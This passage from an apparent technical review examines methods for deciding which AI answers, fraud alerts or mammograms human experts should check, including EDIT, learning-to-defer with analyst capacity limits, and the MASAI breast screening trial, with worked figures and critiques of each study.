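Mirrokni and colleagues tested EDIT on answers by the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to questions from MATH-500 (mathematics), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many fields), PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each test had 250 rounds of ten answers, with at most five reviews a round. In the main version of EDIT, a small text encoder turns each question and answer into 384 numbers, and a logistic regression learns from the reviews to estimate the edit probability. For comparison, Llama itself read the ten answers in each round and chose up to five for review.

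The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the figures in the paper's appendix. The "at random" columns show how many errors an expert would find on average by reviewing the same number of randomly chosen answers.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers in 2,500 | Reviews, EDIT | Errors found | At random | Reviews, Llama's choice | Errors found | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 663 | 1,110 | 520 | 295 | 940 | 412 | 250 |
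| MMLU-Pro | 1,166 | 1,250 | 820 | 583 | 600 | 277 | 278 |
| PopQA | 1,399 | 770 | 575 | 431 | 415 | 312 | 232 |
| GPQA | 1,143 | 1,250 | 736 | 572 | 780 | 350 | 357 |

EDIT beat random selection on all four benchmarks, while Llama's choices were no better than random on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, this may be partly because the model was instructed to leave out its reasoning, so there was often little more than an answer letter to judge.

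The paper's main claim is that EDIT misses fewer errors than Llama's choices do, but EDIT also used more of the expert's time, including about twice as many reviews on MMLU-Pro. The share of reviews that found an error is a fairer comparison. EDIT was well ahead on MMLU-Pro (66% against 46%) and GPQA (59% against 45%), and slightly ahead on MATH-500 (47% against 44%). On PopQA the share was about 75% for both. The PopQA result still favours EDIT, because it used nearly twice as many reviews and the share usually falls as reviews are added.

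The confirmation limit can also leave many errors uncorrected, as it did on PopQA. Mirrokni and colleagues set ε at 17.5% there, to match the low confirmation rate of Llama's choices. EDIT became so selective that it left about 480 of its 1,250 permitted reviews unused, while 824 wrong answers, nearly half of those it skipped, went uncorrected. Using the unused reviews on randomly chosen skipped answers would have found about 230 more errors. Despite EDIT's selectivity, the confirmation rate over all reviews was 25.4%, above the guaranteed limit of 21.9%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the guarantee is for an average over rounds.

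The best way to estimate edit probabilities depended on the model. When Mirrokni and colleagues repeated the tests with answers by Qwen3-32B, asking the model for the probabilities found 94% of the errors on MATH-500, while the learned estimates found 81%. With Llama, the learned estimates found more (78% against 69%).

In another test, longer answers used more of the review budget, and EDIT again missed fewer errors than Llama did when choosing which answers to review. However, length only approximates checking time, and no answer could use more than four times as much of the budget as a median answer.

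### How far the tests resemble real editing

The experiments used a benchmark's answer key instead of expert editors. An answer was labeled as needing an edit if it disagreed with the key. To check these labels, a person judged 200 answers and agreed with the labels on 193. But the person saw the reference answer, which an expert at a company wouldn't have. The check supports the claim that answers marked wrong need editing, but it doesn't show how many of them an expert would notice.

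The program also drew answers with replacement from a fixed pool. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so each answer came up about five times in 2,500 draws. A logistic regression with 384 inputs could partly memorise which of the 500 answers were wrong. Finding the same mistake five times also counted as five discoveries, whereas a company would want to correct it once and reuse the correction. Results on a stream of new questions would probably be worse, at least on this benchmark.

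Finally, the stated purpose is to improve the assistant, but nobody trained a model on the corrections. The experiments instead measure how many errors EDIT finds.

### Leaving an answer unchecked only when it is safe

Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025) study the same lack of feedback in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, but their program starts with no prior knowledge. Each incoming question belongs to one of *N* groups, and all questions in a group have the same answer. The program either sends the question to an expert, who is always right, or guesses and gets no feedback on whether the guess was correct.

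A language model represents each question as a point in a multidimensional space. The method assumes that each group occupies a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If an expert has assigned three questions to the refund group, any question inside the triangle they form must also belong to that group. The program answers a new question alone if it falls inside a region formed by questions the expert has already assigned to one group, and otherwise sends the question to the expert. If the assumption holds, the program makes no errors.

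Réveillard and colleagues measure regret, the reward lost compared with a program that had every answer from the start. Because this method makes no mistakes, its regret is the total reward lost by asking the expert. In *d* dimensions, regret grows no faster than (log *T*)ᵈ over *T* questions, provided the questions are independent draws from one distribution. In one dimension with *N* groups, the expected number of expert calls is at most 2*N*·log(*T* + 1). For ten groups, this limit is about 184 calls for 10,000 questions and 276 for a million.

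The savings don't carry over to ordinary text, because they only become substantial once the number of questions is exponential in the number of dimensions, and the representations in the experiments had between 784 and 4,096. Réveillard and colleagues therefore propose a less cautious version, which makes a guess whenever a question is much closer to one group's shape than to any other. In a test on Quora questions with 1,103 groups, it had lower regret than the three methods they compared it with, but they have no proof for it.

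The result also depends on how the questions are chosen and on the expert being right. Someone who can work out where the program is uncertain before choosing each question can keep picking questions near the boundary between two groups. The program must then keep asking the expert or risking errors, and regret grows in proportion to *T*. If the expert assigned a question to the wrong group, that group's shape would stretch into its neighbour's region, and the program would then answer questions there wrongly without asking anyone.

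### Cheap checks before strong ones

Many systems have a cheap automatic check, such as asking a language model to rate an answer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses the score *w* from this check to decide whether to accept the answer, reject it, or request a strong check, such as inspection by an expert. Rejection makes sense when the assistant can try again.

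If *w* is an accurate probability that the answer is right, the best policy uses two thresholds. Suppose a strong check has a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer a loss of 10, and rejecting a right one a loss of 4. Accepting has an expected loss of 10·(1 − *w*), which is below 1 when *w* is above 0.9. Rejecting has an expected loss of 4·*w*, which is below 1 when *w* is below 0.25. Answers between the two thresholds go to the strong check. This policy adds to Chow's rule the option of rejecting an answer without consulting the expert.

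If 60% of answers are right and a weak check gives every answer a score of 0.6, its probabilities are correct, but they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so every answer still needs a strong check. The number of strong checks saved depends on how often the score is close to 0 or 1.

The score may be inaccurate, so the algorithm adjusts both thresholds using the results of the strong checks. It also sends the strong check a small random sample of the answers it would otherwise have accepted or rejected. Without this sample, if the weak check began to rate everything highly, the algorithm would accept nearly everything and get no evidence of the errors.

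The random checks let Kiyani and colleagues guarantee limits on the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected. These are shares of all wrong answers and all right answers, the usual totals in statistics, which edit discovery does not use. The guaranteed limits include an allowance for chance, which can be large. With a 10% chance of a random check, a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 wrong answers in the stream, the limit is 34 percentage points above the target at 95% confidence. Reducing this to 3 points takes 100,000 wrong answers. In the experiments, both rates settled near the target of 15%, so the allowance is probably much larger than needed.

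On small Sudoku puzzles, where a model fills in one digit at a time, using a strong check on every step solved 44.2% of the puzzles, with an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with an average of 2.87, and weak checks alone solved 33.6%. Reducing strong checks lowered accuracy more on the hardest mathematics problems, from 63.5% to 60% as the average dropped from 2.8 to 2 per problem.

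### Auditing skipped answers at random

A company that uses EDIT can estimate how many errors it missed by having an expert check a random sample of the skipped answers. On MATH-500, EDIT skipped about 1,390 answers, of which 143 were wrong. An expert who checked 100 of the skipped answers would find about 10 errors. The estimated error rate would then be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.5% to 17.4%, or between 75 and 240 missed errors. Since EDIT found 520 errors, the company could conclude that it had caught between 68% and 87% of all errors. Halving the width of the confidence interval requires checking about four times as many answers.

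On this benchmark, EDIT left enough reviews unused to cover the audit. On MMLU-Pro, EDIT used the whole budget, so 100 audits would replace 100 targeted reviews and find about 28 errors instead of up to 66. The company would give up as many as 38 corrections to learn how many errors it was missing.

The sample has to include skipped answers that look safe. If the expert overlooks one error in ten, the estimated error rate will be about 10% too low. The audited answers can also help train the program, which would otherwise never learn from skipped answers.

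Random checks can also control missed errors directly. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), a program requests help whenever its estimate of the benefit is above a threshold, and otherwise with a small fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, each useful random check represents about twenty similar cases, nineteen of which got no help. The program lowers its threshold after a useful random check and raises it slightly when help was useful above the threshold. Among all cases where help would have mattered, this keeps the share missed near a chosen limit, again with an allowance for chance. EDIT has no such limit because it never reviews an answer below its threshold.

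*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) applies random audits to a different task, labelling cells in tissue images. For each cell, a program lists the plausible types. If it lists at most one, it labels the cell itself, and otherwise it leaves the cell for a pathologist. Pathologists also check a random 10% of the cells in every batch, regardless of their lists, and the program uses the results to make later lists longer or shorter. With a 10% error target, one list that omits the true type lengthens later lists as much as nine lists that include it shorten them.

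In the long run, this keeps wrong automatic labels below 10% of the cells outside the audit, even if the tissue changes from one region to the next. In tests, up to 70% of cells needed no expert. But the 10% limit is a share of all unaudited cells, including those left for a pathologist, so if the program labels 70% of them, up to one in seven of its labels could be wrong.

The limit also applies separately to each type of cell, which keeps common types from outweighing rare ones. But a small audit provides little evidence about rare types. In the pancreas images, a batch had about 500 cells, and 2% of all cells were hormone-producing endocrine cells. A 10% audit therefore found about one endocrine cell per batch, so the program would be slow to detect that it had started to mislabel them.

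## Fraud alerts divided among a limited team of analysts

A bank's fraud analysts make mistakes and have different strengths, whereas the edit-discovery method in the previous section assumes that experts are interchangeable and always right. A program screens account applications and flags the suspicious ones, and an analyst accepts or rejects each flagged application. One analyst may be good at spotting stolen identities while another turns away too many honest students. Each can handle only so many alerts a day, so the budget is a list of limits, one per analyst, and the bank has to decide who gets which alert.

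### Deferring to whoever is less likely to be wrong

Chow's rule uses only the model's uncertainty. Learning to defer also uses an estimate, based on past decisions, of how often the expert errs on similar cases, and passes a case to the expert if the expert's expected cost of error is below the model's. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the idea to a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who criticised reject rules for ignoring how well the human performs.

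Suppose every wrong decision costs $100 and an analyst has time for one more alert.

| Alert | Model's chance of error | Analyst's chance of error | Model's expected cost | Analyst's expected cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 38% | $40 | $38 | $2 |
| B | 15% | 3% | $15 | $3 | $12 |

The analyst should get B, even though the model is much less certain about A. Alert A might be an application with almost no history, which anybody would find hard to judge, while B might depend on a forged document that the analyst recognises. If the analyst were wrong on 45% of cases like A, sending A to the analyst would do harm on average, however uncertain the model was.

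Dividing the saving by $100 gives another form of the expected net gain from one review, *p·d* − (1 − *p*)·*h*. Learning-to-defer methods estimate each analyst's chance of error on each case.

### Learning from one decision per alert

Earlier methods for teams usually assumed that every expert had judged every training case. In a bank, one analyst handles each alert, so with nine analysts, eight ninths of those judgments don't exist. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed a method called DeCCaF that can learn from such partial records. It has three parts:

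1. A classifier estimates the probability that an alert is fraud.
2. A second model estimates the probability that a particular analyst would decide the alert correctly. Its inputs are the details of the application and the analyst's identity.
3. A solver divides each batch of alerts among the analysts and the classifier.

The second part uses one model for the whole team. The model can learn from everyone's decisions which applications are hard, and from each analyst's own decisions where that analyst differs from the others. A separate model for each analyst would have only a ninth of the data.

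Missing a fraud costs the bank more than rejecting an honest customer. Alves and colleagues express this as a ratio λ, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed fraud. Their main value is 0.057, which makes one missed fraud as bad as about 17.5 false alarms. In training, each fraud counts fully and each honest application counts as λ. The models then produce a cost-weighted probability of a right decision, which amounts to

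1 − (expected cost of the decision) / (cost if the decision were certainly wrong)

Suppose two analysts are available to review an alert with a 10% chance of fraud. On alerts like this one, analyst 1 misses 20% of frauds and rejects 30% of honest applicants, while analyst 2 misses 50% and rejects 10%. Analyst 2 is right more often, 86% of the time against 71%. But analyst 1 should get the alert, because when errors are weighted by their cost, the probability of a correct decision is 77% for analyst 1 and 64% for analyst 2.

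### Dividing a batch under the capacity matrix

DeCCaF uses a capacity matrix to divide the alerts, because choosing the best decision-maker for each alert separately would give all the work to an analyst who was better than everyone else at everything. The matrix has a row for each batch, such as a day's alerts, and a column for each analyst. Each entry is the number of alerts that the analyst can take from that batch. The solver looks for the assignment with the highest total of cost-weighted probabilities in which every alert goes to exactly one decision-maker and every analyst gets exactly the number in the matrix.

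The next example shows why the whole batch matters when assigning alerts. Each analyst can take one more alert, and the table gives their chances of deciding correctly.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | 95% | 90% |
| Second alert | 90% | 50% |

If each alert in turn goes to the best analyst still free, Ana gets the first and Ben the second, and together they make 1.45 correct decisions on average. Swapping the two alerts raises the average to 1.80, because Ana is better than Ben on both but her lead is much larger on the second.

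Proving that a division is the best possible can take an extremely long time, so Alves and colleagues stop the solver at a time limit. On their machine, limits above 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

Another weakness of the total is that it weights every alert equally. Raising the cost-weighted probability by ten points saves 0.053 missed frauds on an alert with a 50% chance of fraud, but only 0.010 on one with a 5% chance. If a good analyst has one place left, the first alert should get it, but nothing in the total makes the solver choose that alert. Multiplying each probability by the cost at stake would correct this.

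### The test with simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues used a public dataset of one million artificial account applications generated from anonymised real ones. Of the artificial applications, 1.1% are fraudulent. An alert program flagged either about 5% or about 15% of the honest applications, along with the frauds it detected. Nine simulated analysts reviewed the alerts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the application's details and the alert program's score, with weights that differed between analysts. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst on randomly assigned alerts.

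The four baselines were rejecting every alert, leaving every alert to the classifier, assigning alerts at random within each analyst's limit, and using an existing deferral method with a separate model for each analyst. If the best analyst for an alert had reached their limit, the deferral method tried the second best, and so on. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1.

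| Honest applications flagged | False alarms as costly as one missed fraud | Reject all | Classifier alone | Random | Separate models | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
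| 15% | 3.5 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues put the average cost reduction at 8.4%. The rounded figures give a similar average gap between DeCCaF and the separate models, 8.8%. In the second row, DeCCaF costs 1.18 less than the classifier alone, but random assignment saves 0.58 of that. About half of the benefit therefore comes from having analysts at all, and the rest from matching them to alerts.

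In the first row, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, and the estimates of which analyst would be right ranked correct decisions below incorrect ones slightly more than half the time.

Alves and colleagues attribute the advantage over separate models to modelling the team jointly. But DeCCaF also uses a solver to divide the whole batch at once, unlike the separate models. When a missed fraud cost only as much as 3.5 false alarms, the separate models gave more accurate probabilities, yet DeCCaF still had the lower cost in 24 of 25 test variations at both alert rates. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from the solver. Running the separate models with the same solver would show whether it does.

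### What the simulation leaves untested

The gain from having analysts depends on how good they are, which the researchers chose themselves. They set each analyst's average cost close to the classifier's, but never above 70% of the cost of rejecting everything. In four of the six settings, the classifier's cost in the test was above that cap, so the analysts were probably better than the classifier by design. The researchers also assigned only about a tenth of the alerts to the classifier, and few banks would have enough staff to review the other nine tenths.

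The simulated analysts also never got tired, and each alert used the same amount of an analyst's capacity, however long it would have taken to check. Real analysts might perform worse when their mix of cases changes. Alves and colleagues warn that a highly skilled analyst could receive the hardest alerts and look worse in performance reviews than colleagues with easy ones. They suggest giving everyone some randomly assigned alerts so that the bank can compare analysts fairly.

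Real records are also less complete than the dataset. A bank that rejects an application may never learn whether the applicant was honest, so it can't reliably count an analyst's false alarms. The table covers only alerts. At the 5% setting, the alert program flagged about 52% of the frauds in the months used for training and testing deferral, so nearly half never reached an analyst.

### A limit for the day and a limit for the month

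Alves and colleagues set limits for each batch because a monthly limit can allow more alerts on some days than an analyst can review. Suppose an analyst can review 20 alerts a day, or 400 in a month of 20 working days. If 10 alerts need this analyst on each of 15 quiet days and 50 do on each of 5 busy days, the total is 400, and a monthly limit would allow the analyst to take them all. Under a daily limit, the analyst reviews 10 on each quiet day and 20 on each busy day, or 250 in total, and the other 150 go to a colleague or the model.

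A fixed threshold chosen to produce 400 alerts a month would still send 50 to the analyst on a busy day. To stay within the daily limit, the team has to raise the threshold on busy days and can lower it on quiet ones. Saving alerts for a quiet day works only if the customers can wait.

Some deferral methods, such as the one in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024), use the looser kind of limit, one total budget for the whole period. The paper treats deferral as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options and may see only the result of the option it chose. Here the options are a free model and a paid human, and the program estimates whether the human's advantage is worth the price. Its estimates are optimistic so that it also tries options it knows little about. Such a budget limits total spending but doesn't prevent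 too many cases from arriving on the same day.

### Learning the analysts' skills while assigning alerts

DeCCaF needs a history of decisions before it can start. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, learn each decision-maker's skills during the work itself, while the capacity limits already apply. They prove that the best policy gives case *x* to the decision-maker *a* with the highest value of

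μₐ(*x*) − *c*ₐ

where μₐ(*x*) is the probability that *a* gets the case right and *c*ₐ is a price for *a*'s time. The price is higher for people whose time is in greater demand, so a strong analyst gets only the cases where their lead is large enough.

Nobody knows in advance how large a handicap each decision-maker needs, so the program keeps a running count *Q* for each one. If an analyst should get 10% of the cases, *Q* rises by 0.9 when they receive one and falls by 0.1 when someone else does, but never below zero. The program subtracts half of *Q* from the analyst's estimated chance of being right. An analyst whose *Q* starts at zero therefore has a handicap of 45 percentage points after one case, which disappears over the next nine cases if they all go to others. The analyst can still get two cases in a row, but only if their estimated chance of being right on the second is much higher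 than anyone else's.

The gain from choosing which alerts analysts review depends on how differently analysts and the model err. Suppose an analyst has time to review 40% of the alerts. The analyst is 20 percentage points more accurate than the model on 40% of alerts and 10 points less accurate on the rest. Assigning the analyst the alerts where they are more accurate raises overall accuracy by 8 points compared with the model alone, while assigning a random 40% raises it by only 0.8 points on average. If the analyst were instead 2 points more accurate on every alert, which is the same average advantage, reviewing any 40% would raise accuracy by 0.8 points, so the choice of alerts would not matter.

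In the experiments, the method beat random assignment on every dataset, including one where noisy photographs were divided between a person and an image classifier. However, it makes some extra errors because it has to learn skills while assigning cases. When two classifiers each took half of 2,000 medical images, the error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark that estimated the classifiers' skills from the test images and had no capacity limits.

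Wu and colleagues solve only part of a fraud team's problem. They limit each analyst's share of cases over the long run, so a busy day could still overload an analyst. They also count all errors equally and assume that the program gets immediate feedback on whether each decision was right, but a bank may discover a missed fraud months later.

### Training a deferral rule with fewer expert answers

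A company without usable records has to pay experts to judge training cases. If all nine analysts judge 10,000 past alerts, that takes 90,000 decisions before the rule has saved anything. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this cost by consulting at most one expert per case:

1. The program keeps a set of candidate deferral rules.
2. For each training case, it picks one expert at random.
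3. It consults that expert with a probability that depends on how much the candidate rules disagree about sending the case to them. If the rules nearly agree, the answer would teach the program little.
4. It gives more weight to answers that it was unlikely to request, as the labelling method ACT does in its general version.
5. It drops candidate rules that perform clearly worse than the best one.

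On ten datasets, this matched the accuracy of asking every expert about every case. It used roughly 35% to 40% of the expert answers on datasets with two experts, and less than 30% on datasets with three to 26 experts.

Much of that saving comes from asking only one expert per case. With two experts, this alone halves the number of answers, so choosing when to ask reduced it only from 50% to between 35% and 40%. With 26 experts, one answer per case is already less than 4% of the total. A bank's ordinary records already contain one decision per alert, so the method is most useful where no such records exist. The simulated experts were also unusually easy to tell apart, since each was always right about one class and guessed on all the others.

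DeSalvo and colleagues also explain why the usual bandit methods don't fit their problem. Consulting an expert costs money now but improves the deferral rule later, and it is hard to capture both effects in the reward for a single choice.

### When a second opinion repeats the first

When a single analyst decides each alert, the average cost doesn't depend on whether two analysts tend to make the same mistakes. This matters once the bank pays for second opinions. If three analysts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third opinions add nothing, and the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

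Correlations between experts' answers can also save money when the aim is to learn what the group would conclude. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (2023) defines the right answer as the experts' majority vote. With five experts, three matching votes settle it, so the other two needn't vote. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (ICML 2025) also models how the experts' answers are related, and uses this to choose whom to ask and predict the remaining votes. If Ana and Ben give the same answer on 95% of alerts, Ana's answer alone matches the majority of a three-person team at least 95% of the time. The 2025 method substantially reduced the cost of consulting people on two medical problems and two sets of photographs.

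But a method that predicts the majority's decision will also reproduce the majority's mistakes. If the whole team overlooks a new type of fraud, the method will correctly predict that they would accept it. For fraud, the bank should judge second opinions by how many additional errors they catch. A colleague who often disagrees with the first analyst for good reasons may be more useful than one who is slightly more accurate but thinks like the first.

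### Analysts who tire, leave or improve

Most deferral rules assume that an expert's skill stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine people in a photo-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two halves of a session, although all nine had passed the project's attention checks.

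In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model an expert whose fatigue depends on the number of cases already received. Accuracy first rises as the expert warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one of their settings, with a session of 200 cases, the expert starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 reviews, and drops to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. A model that is right 88% of the time would be the better choice after about 70 reviews. Each early review brings that point closer, so the program has to use the expert's most accurate reviews on cases where the model is weak. It learns to do this by trial and error in simulation, with upper and lower limits on the expert's share of the work.

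Mou and colleagues' program tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and adjusts its deferrals accordingly. Because it doesn't assume a particular curve, it also works for someone who recovers after lunch. But it gets results only for cases the expert decided, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no new results and may be slow to detect a recovery. In a fraud team, results could also arrive long after the shift has ended, whereas a count of completed reviews is always up to date. Both methods did better than deferral rules that ignore such changes, but only with simulated experts.

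When an analyst is absent, the bank sets that analyst's capacity to zero in DeCCaF's capacity matrix and doesn't need to retrain the system. This works partly because Alves and colleagues train the classifier on all alerts. Some other methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so the classifier can learn little about the cases that experts usually handle and do badly on them when the experts are away.

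New analysts have no track record. The model in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) lets experts join, leave and return without refitting the estimates for the others. Each consultation also updates the estimates for experts who weren't consulted, since the performance of different experts may change together. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a rule on experts who come and go and whose accuracy can drift between perfect and random.

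The program may miss an analyst's improvement, just as EDIT can't learn from the answers it skips. If the program estimates that an analyst is right on 70% of business accounts and therefore sends them none, its estimate will stay at 70% even when training raises the true figure to 90%. The randomly assigned alerts that Alves and colleagues propose for fair evaluation would solve this too. An analyst who is still at 70% has less than a 4% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 randomly assigned business alerts right, while one who has reached 90% has about a two in three chance.

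## Radiologists' readings in breast cancer screening

A breast cancer screening programme gets better feedback on its errors than a bank's fraud team, because a tumour that radiologists miss often grows until it causes symptoms, and the diagnosis then appears in a cancer registry. Researchers can therefore judge a rule for allocating expert time by what happens to patients, as a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women did. The trial measured effort in readings, where one reading is one radiologist's examination of one woman's mammogram (a set of breast X-rays).

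### Double reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. Each reader either clears the woman or recommends recalling her for further tests. Programmes differ on whether the second reader sees the first reader's opinion, and on who settles disagreements. In the region where the trial took place, the second reader sees the first reader's opinion, and two radiologists reassess difficult cases at a consensus meeting.

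Most second readings of a mammogram don't change the result. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about 2,300 second readings, or about 45 hours of work at 50 readings an hour. Many countries don't have enough radiologists for double reading. Imperial College London puts the UK's shortfall at 29%.

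### How MASAI divided the readings

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The hospital's image archive made the assignment after the X-rays had been taken, so neither the women nor the staff taking the images knew which group a woman was in, but the radiologists did.

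Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how risk scores determined the number of radiologists who read each mammogram in the AI group. A program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Radiologists made every recall decision. If the program failed to produce a score, the mammogram got the usual two readings.

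Lång and colleagues broke down the results by risk score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Radiologists per mammogram | Women recalled | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 259 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 416 | 208 | 14 |

The mammograms that got a second reading contained 85% of the cancers found. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 7%. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the score picks out cancers, because radiologists could see the score and presumably looked harder when it was high.

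Radiologists spent about 600 hours reading the lowest-risk group, at 50 readings an hour. They found six cancers and recalled 253 women who did not have cancer, in some cases because the women had reported symptoms. Lång and colleagues mention that a programme could let the AI clear these mammograms alone, but note that the legal and ethical status of this option is unsettled.

### Results

The table combines the 2025 report with the final report, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An interval cancer is a cancer that screening did not detect, diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In situ cancers have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue.

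| | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| – invasive | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04–1.48) |
| – in situ | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.19) |
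| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives. The interval cancer rates correspond to 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other group.

### Interval cancers as a test of missed errors

Women who are recalled after a mammogram have further tests, which show whether the recall was justified, but women whose mammograms look normal have none. Screening records therefore show how many recalls were false alarms, but not how many cancers the readers missed. The cancer detection rate does not reveal that number either, because a programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women may have missed one more or five more. The same gap arose with AI assistants, where nobody knows how many of the skipped answers were wrong.

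Interval cancers partly fill the gap, and they also matter because they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. But many do not result from reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women in Switzerland with interval cancers. Only 37 of the mammograms (31%) showed signs of cancer. The other tumours were either invisible on the X-ray or had grown since. Conversely, a tumour that was overlooked but grew slowly may not surface within two years, in which case it isn't counted.

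This limits what better reading could achieve. If 31% of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group had been visible, catching all of them would have left 64, about 0.7 times the original number. An AI may also pick up signs that radiologists can't see even in hindsight. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10 at the preceding screening.

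### What "non-inferior" means here

The researchers designed MASAI to show that AI-supported reading is not much worse than double reading. Before the trial, they set a margin of at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group, taking into account the savings in readings. The confidence interval for the ratio ends at 1.18, just inside the margin, so the result counts as non-inferior.

The MASAI trial does not show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. For every 93 interval cancers under double reading, the confidence interval runs from about 60 to 110 under AI-supported reading, so the data fit either a substantial benefit or a modest harm. *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer* (Hall, 2026) introduces the result as a significant decrease, but the test for a difference gave p = 0.41. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial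 would need over a million women, about ten times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The margin allows for 20 percent of 1.76, or about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, while the AI group needed about 920 fewer readings per 1,000. At that limit, the programme would have accepted one more interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved, or about 52 hours of a radiologist's time. Someone who thinks the time saved doesn't justify the extra cancer can accept all the trial's data and still reject its conclusion.

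### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis

Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% under double reading (p = 0.031). This difference should be interpreted cautiously as evidence that readers missed fewer cancers, because about half of it comes from the AI group's larger total of cancers, 420 against 355. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. If the AI group had also had 355 known cancers, 82 of them interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 76.9%.

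Chance may account for some of the 65 additional cancers. Others would have surfaced at the next screening or later, and finding them early could help the patient. The rest may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, which leads to unnecessary treatment.

Hernström and colleagues reply that low-grade in situ cancers, the main concern, did not increase. Each group had three cases of the lowest-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the most common kind of in situ cancer. About half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade and likely to become invasive. The reply is weaker for invasive cancers, because 33 of the 53 additional cases had the lowest grade.

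Luminal A breast cancer has a better prognosis than the other invasive subtypes, so early detection matters most for the others.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Other invasive subtypes, found at screening | 98 | 77 |
| Other invasive subtypes, interval cancers | 43 | 59 |
| Total | 141 | 136 |
| All remaining cancers, found at screening | 240 | 185 |
| All remaining cancers, interval cancers | 39 | 34 |
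| Total | 279 | 219 |

For the more dangerous subtypes, the two groups have almost equal totals, but the AI group has more cancers found at screening and fewer interval cancers, as would be expected if the same tumours were detected earlier. For the remaining cancers, mostly luminal A and in situ, the AI group had 55 more found at screening and no fewer interval cancers. These additional cases might be overdiagnosis. The numbers are small, and neither shift in the dangerous subtypes is statistically conclusive. The next screening round would be a better test, because the AI group should have fewer new cancers if the additional ones were found early.

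### What reallocation contributed

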